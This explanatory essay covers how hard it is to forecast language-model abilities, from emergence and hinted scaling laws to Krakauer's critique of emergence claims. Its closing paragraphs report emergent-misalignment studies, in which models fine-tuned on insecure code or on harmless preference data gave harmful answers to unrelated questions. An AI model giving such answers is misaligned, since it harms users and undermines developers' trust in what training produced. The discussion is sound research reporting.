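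Suppose training has a 30 per cent chance of producing an ability in a small model, 50 per cent in a medium one and 70 per cent in a large one. A developer who trains one of each will find the ability only in the large model about a quarter of the time, and may then report that it emerges at that size. Another developer may find it in the first small model they train. Similarly, the translation networks performed equally well on the directions they were trained on but very differently on untrained ones.

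The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. Two groups also appeared in an experiment closer to real use. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. Every copy of a model three times as large scored at least roughly as well as guessing. Resetting the last layers is a substitute for training large models from scratch, which takes more computation. It is therefore uncertain how much the largest models vary in this way, and developers rarely train one twice to find out.

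Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about arithmetic and other tasks with long answers. The later experiments show that their explanation doesn't cover every jump, and that in some cases the most accurate forecast would be a probability of success.

### Forecasting test scores today

A common method is to predict a large model's loss from its compute and then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, which starts at chance, rises and levels off. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the conversion assumes that the average loss is enough to determine the score and that the relationship between them has this shape.

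Attempts to forecast new capabilities have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in how well they perform tasks. Training data seems to be an important reason, because *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss does correspond to capability when the data stays the same, even if the architecture changes. Forecasts based on loss are therefore more trustworthy for a bigger version of an existing model than for a model trained on a new mix of data.

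Even with the same data, the method fails if all the small models score near zero, since many different curves fit a flat line equally well. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier. They put part of a worked solution into the prompt, either the beginning or a version with some of the words hidden. The hint level H runs from 0 for no help to 1 for the whole solution. Accuracy then roughly follows

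accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. (The full formula can also level off above 0 and below 1.) More compute and more help have similar effects because they enter the same sum.

If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 5, for example, revealing another fifth of the solution would help a model as much as ten times the compute. If a small model then answered half the questions correctly with three fifths of each solution revealed, a model with 1,000 times the compute should answer half of them with no help. This forecast can be made even if the small model solves no questions unaided.

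The researchers tested the hint method on several series of models, using the smallest models' scores to predict those of the largest. The tests were school mathematics problems, a mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard method that used only the scores without hints. In one series, the largest model had at least 1,000 times the compute of any model used to make the prediction, and it scored 25.9 per cent on the school problems. A version of the hint method came within 3 points of that score, while the standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. When models with a tenth of the largest one's compute were included, the standard method's prediction was still 12 points too low.

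That is a big improvement on a problem that many people considered hopeless in 2022. It also shows that an emergent ability, defined as one that is absent in small models and present in large ones, can still be predictable. But half of the errors were larger than 4.3 points, and the researchers were predicting results that already existed. Every version of the method requires someone to have already written a test for the ability, and the most accurate version also requires a stronger model that can already handle the questions. In this case, the stronger model had the solutions in its prompt.

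Language models are not yet good at this kind of forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports an experiment in which recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, predicted how individual training runs would continue. Across the different sources of runs, none did better than repeating the last value. They predicted gains on stretches that stayed flat. Replacing the description of a run's settings with one from a different task did not measurably change their error, which suggests that the models got nothing useful from the description.

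Scaling laws may also apply to abilities that training leaves out. In *Florenz*, Spravil, Houben and Behnke (2025) trained models to translate from English into five languages but to describe pictures only in English and German. They then measured the loss on picture descriptions in Spanish and Chinese. Like zero-shot translation, this combines a trained task with a language the model knows only from another task. The loss fell with compute along a power law with an exponent of −0.15, the same as for English and German. However, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.26 to −0.04, compared with −0.16 to −0.13 for the trained languages. The trend was therefore too uncertain for a precise forecast, since ten times the compute could multiply the loss by anything from 0.55 to 0.91.

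### Abilities that nobody has tested

All the methods above start from a test. Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, argued from four claims in 2022 that this leaves developers of large models in an awkward position.

General performance improves smoothly with scale, so a company can calculate roughly how much a given investment will lower a model's loss. Because a lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, this makes the investment less risky.

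They also claim that performance on a specific task can change abruptly, much as one day's weather is harder to predict than a season's average. GPT-3's addition was one of their main examples, so the dispute about scoring weakens their evidence. But a skill can be hard to forecast even if it improves gradually. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to an arithmetic answer, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as a model learns to add. The average loss falls by only 0.000022. If the total loss is 2, a forecast accurate to 0.5 per cent has an error of about 0.01, some 450 times larger than that fall. Even an excellent forecast of the total loss is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the model will be able to add.

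Ganguli and colleagues also claim that nobody can list everything a language model might be able to do, because people can give it any text as input. An ability may go unnoticed until someone tries the right prompt. One company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, and players found that they could steer it to any other subject. Ganguli and colleagues tried an unusual use themselves and found that larger language models were better at recommending products or films to users, even with very little access to training examples for that task. They describe this as surprising, although the improvement did not involve a jump and the models would have had the ability even if nobody had checked.

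Their last claim is that outputs are open-ended too. Even when the model and prompt are known, it is hard to predict what the model will write or whether the text will be harmful.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" concludes that predictable loss encourages companies to build and release larger models, while unpredictable behaviour prevents them from knowing what they are releasing. The argument holds up well without the disputed claim that abilities appear abruptly, because a harmful ability that improves smoothly will still surprise the developer if nobody measures it.

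Krakauer and colleagues question how much of this should be called emergence. They argue that people who claim new abilities in language models assume that the model has not memorised the answers or found a shortcut, that simpler models lack the ability, and that nobody could have expected it from the training data and the model's size. They say no one has conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

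Krakauer and colleagues also object to comparing sudden gains in a language model's abilities to physical changes such as freezing. Water freezes because of a change in one variable, temperature, and its molecules are all alike. The "scale" of a language model includes billions of separately adjusted parameters and a huge amount of human writing. Krakauer's group calls this "knowledge-in" because the complexity comes from the environment, whereas in water it comes from many simple parts interacting. The more information the text contains about the world, the weaker the case for emergence. Even a real jump in ability would not prove emergence, since a computer program also starts to work suddenly when someone adds the last missing line.

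Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. They discuss a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed a representation of the board. But a later study described what the network had learned as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that it used the board representation. They admit that there is still no theory of which tasks models will master just by growing and which require a change in their internal structure.

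Their criticism is a useful check on claims of surprise. PaLM's ability to use Bengali seemed mysterious only to people who did not know that its training text included Bengali. The criticism is less useful for forecasting, because a developer who searches the training data for signs of an ability must already have that ability in mind.

Knowing the training data may not be enough to predict a model's behaviour. In their work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) chose the insecure code they trained the model on, yet the people they surveyed did not expect it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers ran the survey after they had the result, so it was not a forecast made before the experiment. The respondents also had help that a real forecaster would lack, because the researchers told them which experiment to think about.

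*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that complicates the obvious after-the-fact explanation for emergent misalignment, which is that the effects of training on something harmful in one area spread to others. The researchers fine-tuned models on two harmless datasets, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones, and asked each model eight open questions 150 times. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent in the first case and 4.5 per cent in the second met the criteria for emergent misalignment. Another group had reported 4.0 per cent after training on harmful code. A developer who responded to the original result by screening training data for harmful examples would have let both harmless datasets through.
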